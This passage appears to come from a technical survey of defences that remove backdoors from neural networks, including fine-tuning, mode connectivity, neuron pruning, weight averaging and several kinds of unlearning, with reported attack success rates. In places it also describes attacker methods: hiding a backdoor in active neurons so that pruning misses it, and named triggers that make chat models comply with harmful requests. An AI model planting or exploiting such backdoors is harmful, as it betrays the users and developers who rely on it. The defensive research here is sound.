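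| Patch | 93.8% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Warping | 98.9% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Input-specific | 98.4% | 65.9% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| Blended image | 97.7% | 82.2% | 55.0% | 4.9% |
| Low-frequency | 99.1% | 93.9% | 75.5% | 3.8% |
| Average ASR, ten attacks | 95.7% | 38.8% | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Average clean accuracy | 91.2% | 91.8% | 91.5% | 92.1% |

Attention distillation did better than plain fine-tuning on average but failed against some of the same attacks. Li and colleagues had reduced the ASR of a blended trigger to 4.0%, but they used a smaller network and chose β for that attack.

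### Mode connectivity repair

Two networks of the same design, trained separately, usually have very different weights. A straight line between the two sets of weights often passes through networks that classify badly, but a curve can connect them through networks that all classify well. Researchers call this mode connectivity. Zhao, Chen and colleagues used it to repair backdoored networks in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020). IBM, where several of them worked, has applied for a patent on the technique.

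Suppose that a defender has two suspect networks with weights w₁ and w₂. A quadratic Bezier curve between them is

w(t) = (1−t)²w₁ + 2t(1−t)θ + t²w₂, with t between 0 and 1

The third set of weights, θ, determines how the curve bends. The defender keeps w₁ and w₂ fixed and trains θ on clean data to minimise the average loss at random points along the curve. The repaired network is a point on the trained curve. At t = 0.1, for example, its weights are 0.81w₁ + 0.18θ + 0.01w₂.

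The models at the two ends of the curve can both have the same backdoor, yet most models between them do not. Training the curve on clean data keeps clean accuracy high, but nothing in that training preserves the response to the trigger. Random changes to the weights did not have the same effect: when Zhao and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of a backdoored network, the copies typically had low clean accuracy and a high attack success rate.

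They tested the repair on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, after poisoning 10% of the training data with a patch. Before the repair, the ASR was at least 98%, and clean accuracy was 85% to 87% on CIFAR-10 and 92% to 95% on SVHN. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR.

| Dataset | Clean images | Point on the curve | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 88% / 1.1% | 84% / 1.5% |
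| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 77% / 3.3% | 74% / 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 63% / 2.5% | 46% / 2.8% |
| SVHN | 2,500 | 96% / 2.5% | 96% / 14% |
| SVHN | 250 | 89% / 4.3% | 89% / 63% |
| SVHN | 50 | 82% / 16% | 76% / 60% |

On CIFAR-10, both methods removed the backdoor, and the curve's main advantage was that it preserved more accuracy. On SVHN, the curve also removed much more of the backdoor. The repair still worked when the attacker had trained the two networks so that a whole curve between them was backdoored. The defender's new curve avoided the backdoor, although fewer of its points were safe.

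Most defenders have only one suspect network, so Zhao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a copy of it and training a curve through weight space that connects the original to the copy. In their example, fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images had already removed the backdoor from the copy. The trigger never worked on one network along a curve trained on 250 images, but that network had lower clean accuracy than the copy, so the defender could have used the copy instead.

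The defender also has to choose t without knowing the trigger. Clean accuracy is usually best near the ends of the curve, but the backdoor survives there. In Li and colleagues' tests, the model at t = 0.3 had an average ASR of 25.6%, and 64.3% for a blended trigger.

### A retest in 2026

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) repeated several of these repairs with different random seeds. They used BackdoorBench, a public toolkit for comparing attacks and defences, and counted a repair as successful if it left an ASR of at most 5%. When 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned with a patch trigger, plain fine-tuning and attention distillation succeeded with all 11 seeds. So did fine-pruning, which switches off some neurons before fine-tuning. Against four other attacks, including the blended and low-frequency ones, the three repairs succeeded in only 1 of a total of 69 runs.

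Plain fine-tuning worked at a 10% poisoning rate in Min and colleagues' tests, but a high poisoning rate alone does not make it reliable, because the outcome also depends on the trigger, the network and the training settings. Xu and colleagues tested a different network with 5% poison and found that plain fine-tuning removed even the patch backdoor in only one of eight runs. ASR averaged 37% after plain fine-tuning and 48% after attention distillation.

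Whether a repair works also depends on how the network was originally trained. BackdoorBench normally lowers the learning rate gradually during training. When the patch-backdoored networks were trained at a constant rate instead, the three repairs succeeded in 15 of 33 runs rather than all 33.

This setting also explains why some repairs seemed to improve clean accuracy. For the warping and colour-reduction attacks, BackdoorBench never lowered the learning rate, so the networks were undertrained, and the repairs raised accuracy by finishing the training rather than by removing a backdoor. Xu and colleagues applied the same repairs to nearly identical networks trained with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a backdoor. With the settings for the warping attack, the three repairs raised clean accuracy by an average of 1.8 points. After Xu and colleagues corrected the learning rate,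 the repairs lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points.

An owner who is unsure whether a network has a backdoor at least risks little accuracy by fine-tuning it. On properly trained networks without backdoors, plain fine-tuning reduced clean accuracy by about 0.1 points and attention distillation by about 0.3. FST, which had the best results at low poisoning rates, was not included in the retest. A low ASR may also be temporary. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, a different team, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), found that networks repaired by three other methods could quickly relearn their backdoors.

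## Repair by pruning neurons and editing weights

Fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor because clean data produces almost no gradient for the weights that carry it. Pruning avoids this by switching off the neurons those weights belong to. It relies on the assumption that a backdoor occupies a small set of neurons that the model does not need to process clean inputs.

Simple triggers can fit this premise very well. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, planted a backdoor in a four-layer network that reads handwritten digits. Switching off just two neurons in the second layer reduced the ASR to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. In the next layer, even pruning 150 neurons left an ASR of 4.42%, and accuracy fell to 92.48%. The defender therefore has to find the right neurons, and the methods differ mainly in how they do this. (In a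 convolutional network, pruning a "neuron" means switching off a whole channel.)

### Fine-pruning

Gu and colleagues had noticed that some neurons stay silent on clean inputs and fire only when the trigger appears. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned this observation into a repair:

1. Run clean examples through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
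2. Prune the neurons one by one, starting with the quietest, and measure clean accuracy each time.
3. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen too far, by about 4% in the experiments.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

The first neurons pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them has no effect. The next ones respond only to the trigger, and removing them sharply lowers the ASR. Further pruning removes neurons necessary for normal classification, and clean accuracy falls. The defender can see only the fall in clean accuracy, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger. In the experiments, the ASR dropped only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned.

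Liu and colleagues tested three backdoored models: a face recogniser triggered by sunglasses, a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector triggered by a Post-it note. Pruning without fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs.

### Hiding a backdoor in busy neurons

Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who expects this defence can put the backdoor in neurons that the defender would not prune first. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its least active neurons, and trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the remaining neurons learn both the ordinary task and the backdoor. The attacker then restores the pruned neurons with lower biases, which keep them inactive. A defender who starts by pruning the least active neurons removes these decoys and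 leaves the backdoor in place. In the face recogniser, the backdoor survived until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

However, clean inputs now activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so fine-tuning can change their weights. This is why the method combines pruning with fine-tuning. The table shows the ASR for the ordinary attack and for the one designed to evade pruning. For traffic signs, where any wrong label counts as a success, the ASR is the share of its accuracy that the network loses when the trigger is present.

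| Task | Attack | Before repair | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Evasive | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Evasive | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Evasive | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. It has done much worse against newer attacks. In Xu and colleagues' retest, for example, it reliably removed only the patch backdoor.

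### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang look for sensitive neurons instead of inactive ones. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing δ and ξ to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. Under the same limit on δ and ξ, backdoored networks make more errors than clean ones, mostly by misclassifying images as the target class. BAN later used this effect to detect backdoors. A slight increase in an inactive neuron's weights and bias can activate it, and if the neuron belongs to the backdoor, the network predicts the target class.

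To decide which neurons to prune, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) learns a mask *m* with one number between 0 and 1 for each of the *n* neurons. It solves

min_(m∈[0,1]ⁿ) [ αL(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max_(δ,ξ∈[−ε,ε]ⁿ) L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

Here *w* and *b* are the network's weights and biases, L is the loss on the clean set, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by that neuron's number. The first term is the loss of the masked network, which has to stay low to preserve accuracy. The second is the loss after the most damaging change that the limit ε allows, which stays low only if the mask has weakened the sensitive neurons. The constant α balances the two terms. At 0.2, the value used in the experiments, the second term has four times the weight of the first.

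The program alternates between one step that makes δ and ξ more harmful and one step that improves the mask. After 2,000 rounds, it prunes every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged. The ResNet-18 network used in most of these tests has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so the program can learn the mask from very few images.

With 500 clean images, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-pruning left an average ASR of 21.3%. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate left an average ASR of 3.0% but lowered accuracy by 7 points.

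Clean networks have sensitive neurons too, so a stronger search is not always better. Against a blended trigger with ε = 0.4, ANP pruned 233 neurons and left an ASR of 0.5% when it took one step to find δ and ξ. With ten steps, it pruned 296 neurons but left an ASR of 31.3%. So many neurons had become sensitive that sensitivity no longer identified the ones that belonged to the backdoor. A defender without the trigger would not have noticed the failure, because clean accuracy was slightly higher with ten steps than with one.

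### When clean and backdoor neurons overlap

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) failed against a feature-collision attack, which makes the backdoor's features match clean ones. ANP pruned 199 neurons and lowered clean accuracy from 94.7% to 82.0%, but the attack still worked 74.8% of the time. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) reported this result in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* and proposed a method that handles the attack better.

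Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) first damages the network deliberately, using gradient ascent on a few clean images to raise the loss until accuracy is no better than guessing. This mostly erases the network's ability to classify clean images, but the backdoor survives, and the damaged network tends to assign every image to the target class. RNP then freezes the damaged weights and learns a mask over the filters (the groups of weights that each produce one channel) to reduce the loss on the same images. The mask can only weaken filters, so it should weaken the ones that push images towards the target class. The defender prunes those filters from the original network.

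The recovery step has to work at a coarser level than the damage step. When Li and colleagues let both steps change individual neurons, the recovery restored the clean features but hardly affected the backdoor.

They compared the repairs on 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images for each repair:

| Repair | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy | ASR of feature collision |
|---|---|---|---|
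| None | 96.3% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Fine-pruning | 56.5% | 85.8% | 98.5% |
| Attention distillation | 13.7% | 88.1% | 36.1% |
| ANP | 14.3% | 90.6% | 74.8% |
| RNP | 5.0% | 92.2% | 1.8% |

RNP pruned 41 neurons, less than 1% of the network, to remove a patch backdoor, but 155 to remove the feature-collision one. A backdoor can therefore spread over more neurons when its trigger is complex or its features resemble clean ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RNP also works less well when the attacker poisons 1% of the data or less, because the backdoor's neurons are then harder to distinguish from clean ones. In small networks such as EfficientNet, reducing the ASR lowered accuracy too much.

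For some attacks, RNP damaged the model more when it had more clean data. Clean accuracy fell from almost 90% with 500 images to below 30% with 5,000. The effect was strongest for two attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, probably because RNP pruned more clean neurons by mistake.

### Pruning without any data

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, search for suspicious channels in the weights alone. A small trigger can change a backdoored network's answer, so some of its channels should react strongly to small changes in the image. A function's Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity. It is the smallest L for which

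‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for all inputs *x* and *x′*. If a channel has a constant of 5, changing the image by a distance of 1 changes the channel's output by at most 5.

The exact constant is hard to calculate, but the weights give an upper bound. For channel *k* in layer *l*, whose output is F_k^(l), the bound is

‖F_k^(l)‖_Lip ≤ ‖w_k^(l)‖_Lip · Π_(i<l) σ(W^(i))

where w_k^(l) contains the channel's own weights and σ(W^(i)) is the largest factor by which an earlier layer can stretch its input. The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so the defender only needs to compare the first factor. The method prunes any channel whose value is more than *u* standard deviations above the layer's average.

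With u = 3, it reduced the average ASR of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. The repair took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. At poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the ASR after repair was never much above 10%.

The right threshold *u* depends on the network. Values between 3 and 4 worked for most designs, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. When Zheng and colleagues lowered *u* towards 0, they pruned nearly every channel, and the success rate of some attacks rose to 100% because the network's predictions no longer made sense. A defender with no data cannot catch such a failure by checking clean accuracy. An attacker who controls the training could also try to keep the suspicious weights small, which none of the seven attacks was designed to do.

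### Averaging several models

A defender can also weaken a backdoor without locating it. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, average the weights of a suspect model, W_p, with those of n − 1 other models:

W′ = (1/n)(W_p + W_1 + … + W_(n−1))

The models share the same architecture and task. As a simplification, each is the same base model plus a change T that it needs for the task and a change B_i that creates its own backdoor. The average is then the base model plus T plus (B_1 + … + B_n)/n. It keeps all of T but only 1/n of each B_i, which may be too weak to change the answer. The other models can therefore have backdoors too, as long as these differ.

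Arora and colleagues tested this on BERT, an early language model, which they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned 20% of the training data. The table shows the ASR for five kinds of trigger, and the last column shows how often a clean model makes the same mistakes.

| Trigger | Before repair | Averaged with one clean model | Five backdoored models averaged | Clean model |
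|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Added sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 41.4% |

Averaging five backdoored models worked better than averaging one backdoored model with one clean model, probably because each backdoored model contributed a fifth of the average instead of half. Clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. On the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, averaging left a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 26.5%, compared with 15.4% for a clean model.

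To repair a model by averaging weights, the defender needs several compatible models whose backdoors come from different sources. If all the models learned the same backdoor from one poisoned public dataset, averaging would preserve it along with their ability to do the task.

### Critical neurons in language models

Most of these pruning methods were designed for classifiers. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) adapted pruning to chat models with backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests, in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They noticed that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's middle-layer activations more like those for a harmless one. Their method, DeCNIP, therefore searches for three-token strings that make the model's output for harmful requests resemble its output for harmless ones.

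The strings the search found were mostly gibberish and looked nothing like the planted triggers, but they made the model comply with harmful requests about as often. Some may be ordinary jailbreaks, like the ones Hughes and colleagues found with similar searches. They are still useful for the repair if they activate the same neurons as the trigger.

DeCNIP next examines the MLP blocks, the parts of a language model's layers that process each token separately. For each neuron, it calculates the average activation on harmful requests with the strings, A_trig, and on harmful and harmless requests without them, A_normal. It selects a neuron if both values are positive and

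A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal)/A_normal > λ

With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, for example, it selects a neuron whose activation rises from 2 to 3.5 but not one whose activation rises from 10 to 11.5. In two of the three weight matrices in each block, it also selects neurons whose activation changes sign and shifts by more than η. It then multiplies the selected neurons' weights by 0.1. This changes only about 0.1% of the neurons.

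Li and colleagues tested DeCNIP on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four attacks. Two of the attacks trained the model to respond to "Discussing OpenAI" or "Current year: 2024". A third, JailbreakEdit, used the trigger "cf", and the fourth, BadEdit, wrote the trigger "BadMagic" directly into the weights. A defender with the original weights could look for such edits by comparing them with the suspect model's weights, but DeCNIP does not need a reference model.

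On harmful requests with the original triggers, DeCNIP reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 65.2% to 2.5%, while the best of seven other defences reduced it to 22.6%. With DeCNIP, BadEdit's ASR was at most 5.1% in any model. The worst result was 16.3%, for "Discussing OpenAI" in Llama 2. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers kept only strings that reached 90% of the planted trigger's success rate, a rate that a real defender would not know.

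Setting the selected neurons' weights to zero ruined the models. Llama 3.1 normally solved 48.9% of the problems in a coding test. It solved 47.9% after DeCNIP reduced these weights to a tenth of their original values, but only 0.5% when the researchers set them to zero. The neurons that react most to the trigger are therefore also essential for ordinary tasks, which contradicts the premise that a backdoor occupies separate neurons. DeCNIP works because weakening these neurons enough to disable the backdoor does little damage to the model's other abilities.

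The range of scaling factors that remove a backdoor without harming the model can be narrow. In Qwen3, multiplying the weights by 0.25 instead of 0.1 raised the attack success rate from 4.7% to 41.7%. In Qwen2.5, multiplying by 0.1 lowered the average score in a conversation test from 8.2 to 7.4 out of 10.

To use DeCNIP against a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, a defender would have to know about that behaviour and choose different prompts to expose it. The method also leaves the attention layers unchanged, so it may miss a backdoor that depends on them.

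## Unlearning triggers and poisoned data

Researchers use "unlearning" for two different defenses, which the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists side by side. A defender who has a trigger, even a reconstructed one, can train the model to ignore it, and does not need the training data to do so. A defender who knows which training examples the attacker poisoned can try to cancel what the model learned from them. This second defense does not require the trigger, so it can also be used against poisoning that has none.

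### Retraining with a reconstructed trigger

Wang and colleagues used the triggers that Neural Cleanse had reconstructed to repair the same six networks. They took a clean 10% sample of the training data (or all of it, for the small dataset of public figures), added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those images, and kept the correct labels. They then fine-tuned the network on this data for one epoch. A stop sign with the reconstructed trigger is still labeled "stop sign", so the network's loss rises when it predicts "speed limit". This produces a gradient against the backdoor, which clean images alone rarely provide.

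The table gives clean accuracy followed by the attack success rate (ASR) of the attacker's real trigger. The last two columns show the same fine-tuning with the real trigger and with no trigger.

| Network | Before | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% / 99.9% | 97.7% / 0.6% | 97.8% / 0.3% | 97.4% / 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 96.5% / 97.4% | 92.9% / 0.1% | 90.1% / 0.2% | 92.0% / 95.7% |
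| Faces from YouTube videos | 97.5% / 97.2% | 97.9% / 6.7% | 97.9% / 0% | 97.8% / 95.1% |
| Faces of public figures | 95.7% / 97.0% | 97.4% / 6.1% | 97.4% / 1.4% | 97.7% / 93.3% |
| Faces, square trigger | 70.8% / 99.9% | 79.2% / 3.7% | 79.6% / 0% | 79.5% / 10.9% |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 71.4% / 97.6% | 78.8% / 0% | 79.6% / 0% | 79.5% / 0% |

In the first four networks, the repair depended on the reconstructed trigger, which worked almost as well as the real one. In the last two, training on clean images accounted for most of the repair. The attack on those networks had retuned particular neurons, and a little clean training was enough to disrupt them. The attack had also lowered the networks' accuracy on clean images, which explains why the repair raised it.

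Wang and colleagues also tried pruning the neurons that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. This worked on the first four networks but not on the one with the square trigger, where the reconstruction looked little like the original. In that network, pruning 30% of the neurons in one layer cut the success rate of the reconstructed trigger to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

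Unlearning a harmless pattern barely reduces accuracy. When Wang and colleagues repaired classes that Neural Cleanse had wrongly flagged, clean accuracy fell by less than one point. An owner who suspects a backdoor can therefore unlearn a pattern for every class without first identifying the targets. They did this with a traffic-sign network in which all 43 classes were targets, far too many for the anomaly index to work, and the average ASR fell to 2.83%.

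### I-BAU

Unlearning a reconstructed trigger works only if the search finds a suitable pattern. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combined the search and the repair in one problem:

min_θ max_(‖δ‖≤C) H(δ, θ), where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σ_i L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

The inner part searches for one change δ that causes as many errors as possible when added to all *n* clean images. The constant C limits the size of the change. The change must be the same for every image because a trigger works on many images. The outer part adjusts the weights θ so that the network classifies the images correctly despite the change. The defender does not need to know the target class or assume that there is only one.

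The obvious approach is to alternate between finding δ and updating θ. Zeng and colleagues ran it 20 times on one backdoored network, and the ASR fell slowly and erratically. One problem is that the worst δ depends on the weights, so it shifts whenever they change. Their method, I-BAU, takes this into account. If δ(θ) is the change that the search finds for weights θ, the chain rule gives the full gradient:

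∇ψ(θ) = ∇_θ H + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∇_δ H

The first term is the ordinary gradient with δ held fixed. The second accounts for the shift in δ. To find dδ/dθ, I-BAU uses the fact that the slope ∇_δ H is zero at a maximum inside the limit. Differentiating that condition with respect to θ gives

∇²_δδ H · dδ/dθ + ∇²_δθ H = 0, so dδ/dθ = −(∇²_δδ H)⁻¹ ∇²_δθ H

At an exact maximum, ∇_δ H is zero and the correction vanishes. In practice the search stops after a few steps, so ∇_δ H is not zero and the correction matters, although the formula for dδ/dθ is then only approximate. The matrix dδ/dθ is far too large to store because it has an entry for every combination of a pixel value and a weight. I-BAU needs only its product with ∇_δ H, which an iterative solver can estimate in a few rounds.

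Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the data poisoned. They repaired it with 5,000 clean images. The table shows the ASR for some of the attacks. In the "next class" attack, the trigger makes the model assign each image to the class after its true one.

| Attack | Before repair | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.3% | 8.8% | 12.3% |
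| Blended image | 99.8% | 34.0% | 13.0% |
| Low-frequency trigger | 99.2% | 46.9% | 18.3% |
| Next class | 85.0% | 82.9% | 10.5% |
| Seven triggers, seven targets | 98.4% | no trigger found | 13.0% |

The researchers count a defense as successful when it lowers the attack success rate to about 10%, because random guessing among ten classes would hit the target that often. I-BAU's main advantage was against attacks with many target classes, though clean accuracy fell from 86.0% to 77.4% in the network with seven triggers. With a single target, clean accuracy fell by one to three percentage points.

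These results are somewhat flattering to I-BAU. On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues reported its results at the point where its clean accuracy had dropped to about the level of the best competing method, a stopping rule that a real defender could not use. On traffic signs, they used a fixed 100 rounds, and I-BAU did even better, with an ASR of at most 5.1% against single triggers and slightly higher clean accuracy than before.

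I-BAU took an average of 6.8 seconds to bring the ASR below 20% on CIFAR-10, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. With only 100 clean images, it reduced the ASR of a watermark trigger to 4.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%.

### LoRA as Oracle

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, use small adapters both to find the target class and to decide how much to repair. For each class, they train a LoRA adapter that pushes the suspect network towards that class. They expect a backdoored network to need less of a push towards the target class, because it already contains a shortcut to it. If W is the weight matrix of one layer and ΔW_c the adapter's change for class *c*, they calculate

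E_c = ‖ΔW_c‖ / ‖W‖ and C_c = ⟨W, ΔW_c⟩ / (‖W‖ ‖ΔW_c‖)

E_c is the relative size of the change, and C_c measures how well it lines up with the existing weights. After scaling both across the classes with the median and the MAD, as in the anomaly index, the score is

P_c = z(C_c) − z(E_c)

A class scores 5 if its change is three scaled deviations smaller than the median and two scaled deviations better aligned. The class with the highest score is the suspected target. With 20% poison, it was the true target in 86.7% of networks, compared with 79.6% for K-Arm and 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. Alignment alone identified the true target in 67.2% of networks, and size alone did so in 73.3%.

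Arazzi and Nocera calculate the score twice, once with clean images of each class and once with images synthesised from the network itself. If both scores identify the same class, the defender repairs only that class. If they differ, the defender repairs a slightly larger group of classes. This limits unnecessary repairs, each of which lowers clean accuracy by about two points. In a test on 89 networks, the two scores identified the same class in 70% of networks, and that class was the target in 98.4% of those cases. When the scores differed, the larger group contained the target in only 63.0% of cases.

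The repair is similar to Wang and colleagues'. The defender reconstructs a trigger for the suspected class and adds it to clean images with correct labels, but trains only an adapter and keeps the original weights frozen. If the reconstructed mask covers much of the image, the search has probably failed, so the defender fine-tunes on clean images instead. The table gives averages over networks in which the method had correctly identified the target.

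| Repair | Clean accuracy | Mean ASR | Median ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA as Oracle | 78.2% | 19.9% | 9.7% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 76.9% | 32.2% | 9.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 72.6% | 32.6% | 12.8% |
| Attention distillation | 64.5% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| I-BAU | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.6% |

LoRA as Oracle preserved the most accuracy, but I-BAU removed more of the backdoor. The gap between its mean and median ASR comes from a few settings in which it often failed, such as a blended trigger on handwritten digits, where the average ASR was 48.5%. I-BAU's low accuracy contrasts with Zeng and colleagues' results and suggests it needs careful tuning for each network.

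The method is much less reliable when the attacker uses little poison. On CIFAR-10, the classes selected for repair included the target in 96% of networks with 20% poison but in only 42% with 1%. Arazzi and Nocera argue that their method at least avoids high-confidence errors, because it selects more classes when the result is uncertain. But at 1% poison, the two scores agreed on about 11 of 24 networks and were wrong in more than half of those.

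### Sharded retraining

Unlearning poisoned data starts with a list of the poisoned examples, perhaps from a detector that examines training data. Exact unlearning removes their influence by retraining without them, and organizes the original training so that less of it has to be repeated.

The best-known scheme is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. The developer divides the training data into S parts and trains a separate model f_s on each part D_s. The models then vote on every input:

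f(x) = argmax_y Σ_s 1[f_s(x) = y]

The term in brackets is 1 if model *s* chooses label *y* and 0 otherwise. To delete a set of examples U, the developer retrains only the models whose training data D_s included any of them, leaving those examples out. Saving checkpoints during training shortens retraining further, because a model can restart from the last checkpoint before it was trained on a deleted example.

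The saving depends on how many parts contain poison. If *k* poisoned examples are spread at random over S parts, the expected number of models to retrain is

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

With 20 parts, removing one example means retraining one model, removing ten means retraining about eight, and removing the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments means retraining practically all 20. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* also notes that exact methods become less efficient as the number of deletions grows. A developer who kept each data source in a single part would have less to retrain if all the poison came from one source. SISA must also be set up before training, so it does not help someone who has downloaded an ordinary model.

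### Gradient ascent and influence functions

Approximate unlearning edits the existing model. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which anti-backdoor learning also uses in its last stage. It raises the loss on the poisoned examples:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + η∇L_U(θ_t), where L_U(θ) = (1/|U|) Σ_((x,y)∈U) ℓ(f_θ(x), y)

This is fast because U is usually small. But the usual classification loss has no upper limit, so running ascent for too long ruins the model. Ascent also pushes the network away from the planted label without pushing it toward the correct one. A variant called NegGrad+ is meant to limit the damage by also training on the remaining data. It minimises βL_R − (1 − β)L_U, where L_R and L_U are the losses on the remaining data and on U, and β sets the balance between them.

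Influence functions estimate how the trained weights would change if some examples had been missing. Suppose that the weights θ̂ minimise the average loss over *n* examples, so the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Without the examples in U, they no longer cancel, and the update moves the weights to approximately where they would cancel again:

θ′ = θ̂ + (1/n) H⁻¹ Σ_(z∈U) ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.

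Suppose a model has a single weight θ, the data are 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the loss on each number z is (θ − z)²/2. The best θ is the mean, 2. To delete the 8, the update uses its gradient, 2 − 8 = −6, and H = 1, which gives θ′ = 2 − 6/4 = 0.5. Retraining without the 8 would give 0, so the update covers most of the distance. The error grows with the effect of the deleted examples, so it tends to be larger for poison, which attackers choose for its effect on the model.

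Influence functions are also harder to apply to neural networks, because the weights rarely sit at an exact minimum and the Hessian is too large to use without approximation. A network with 11 million weights has a Hessian with about 10¹⁴ entries. In *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues tried to use influence functions to trace one triggered test example back to the poison in the training data, but even an advanced version called EK-FAC did not do this reliably.

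### A test with all the poison identified

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) gave eight approximate unlearning methods a complete list of the poisoned examples. They tested the methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a small language model, GPT-2, fine-tuned on film reviews. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training or fine-tuning, which meant ten epochs for ResNet-18 and one for GPT-2.

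The methods included gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB, selective synaptic dampening (SSD) and several kinds of further training on the remaining data. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on the poisoned examples and agree with it on the rest. SSD shrinks the weights that matter most for the poisoned examples.

The researchers used four attacks. One lowered the image network's general accuracy. Another made it misclassify a chosen test image, and a third made GPT-2 misjudge reviews containing the word "Disney". The fourth, Gaussian poisoning, was a harmless measuring device. It added random noise ξ to 750 training images and left their labels correct. To check whether a trained network retains a trace of the noise, the researchers calculate

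I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original, noise-free image. If the network never trained on the noise, I follows a standard normal distribution. Training on it shifts the average slightly. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise, the test recognised 2.8% of the noise in the training set. Perfect unlearning would reduce this to 1%.

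The table shows the results for some of the methods. The accuracy attack used 1,250 poisoned images.

| Method | Accuracy after the accuracy attack | Noise recognised | Accuracy after Gaussian poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 69.6% | 2.8% | – |
| Retraining from scratch | 89.2% | 1% | 89.9% |
| Continued training on the remaining data | 86.7% | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| Continued training of the last layers | 63.8% | 2.7% | 90.2% |
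| Retraining of the last layers | 43.3% | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| NegGrad+ | 10% | 2.4% | 85.0% |

Continuing to train on the remaining data undid most of the damage from the accuracy attack but did not remove the Gaussian poisons. Gradient ascent removed some of them but made the network unusable. Adding noise to the updates during continued training came closest to succeeding on Gaussian poisons, with 1.5% of them recognised and an accuracy of 87.3%, but on GPT-2 it lowered accuracy by up to ten points.

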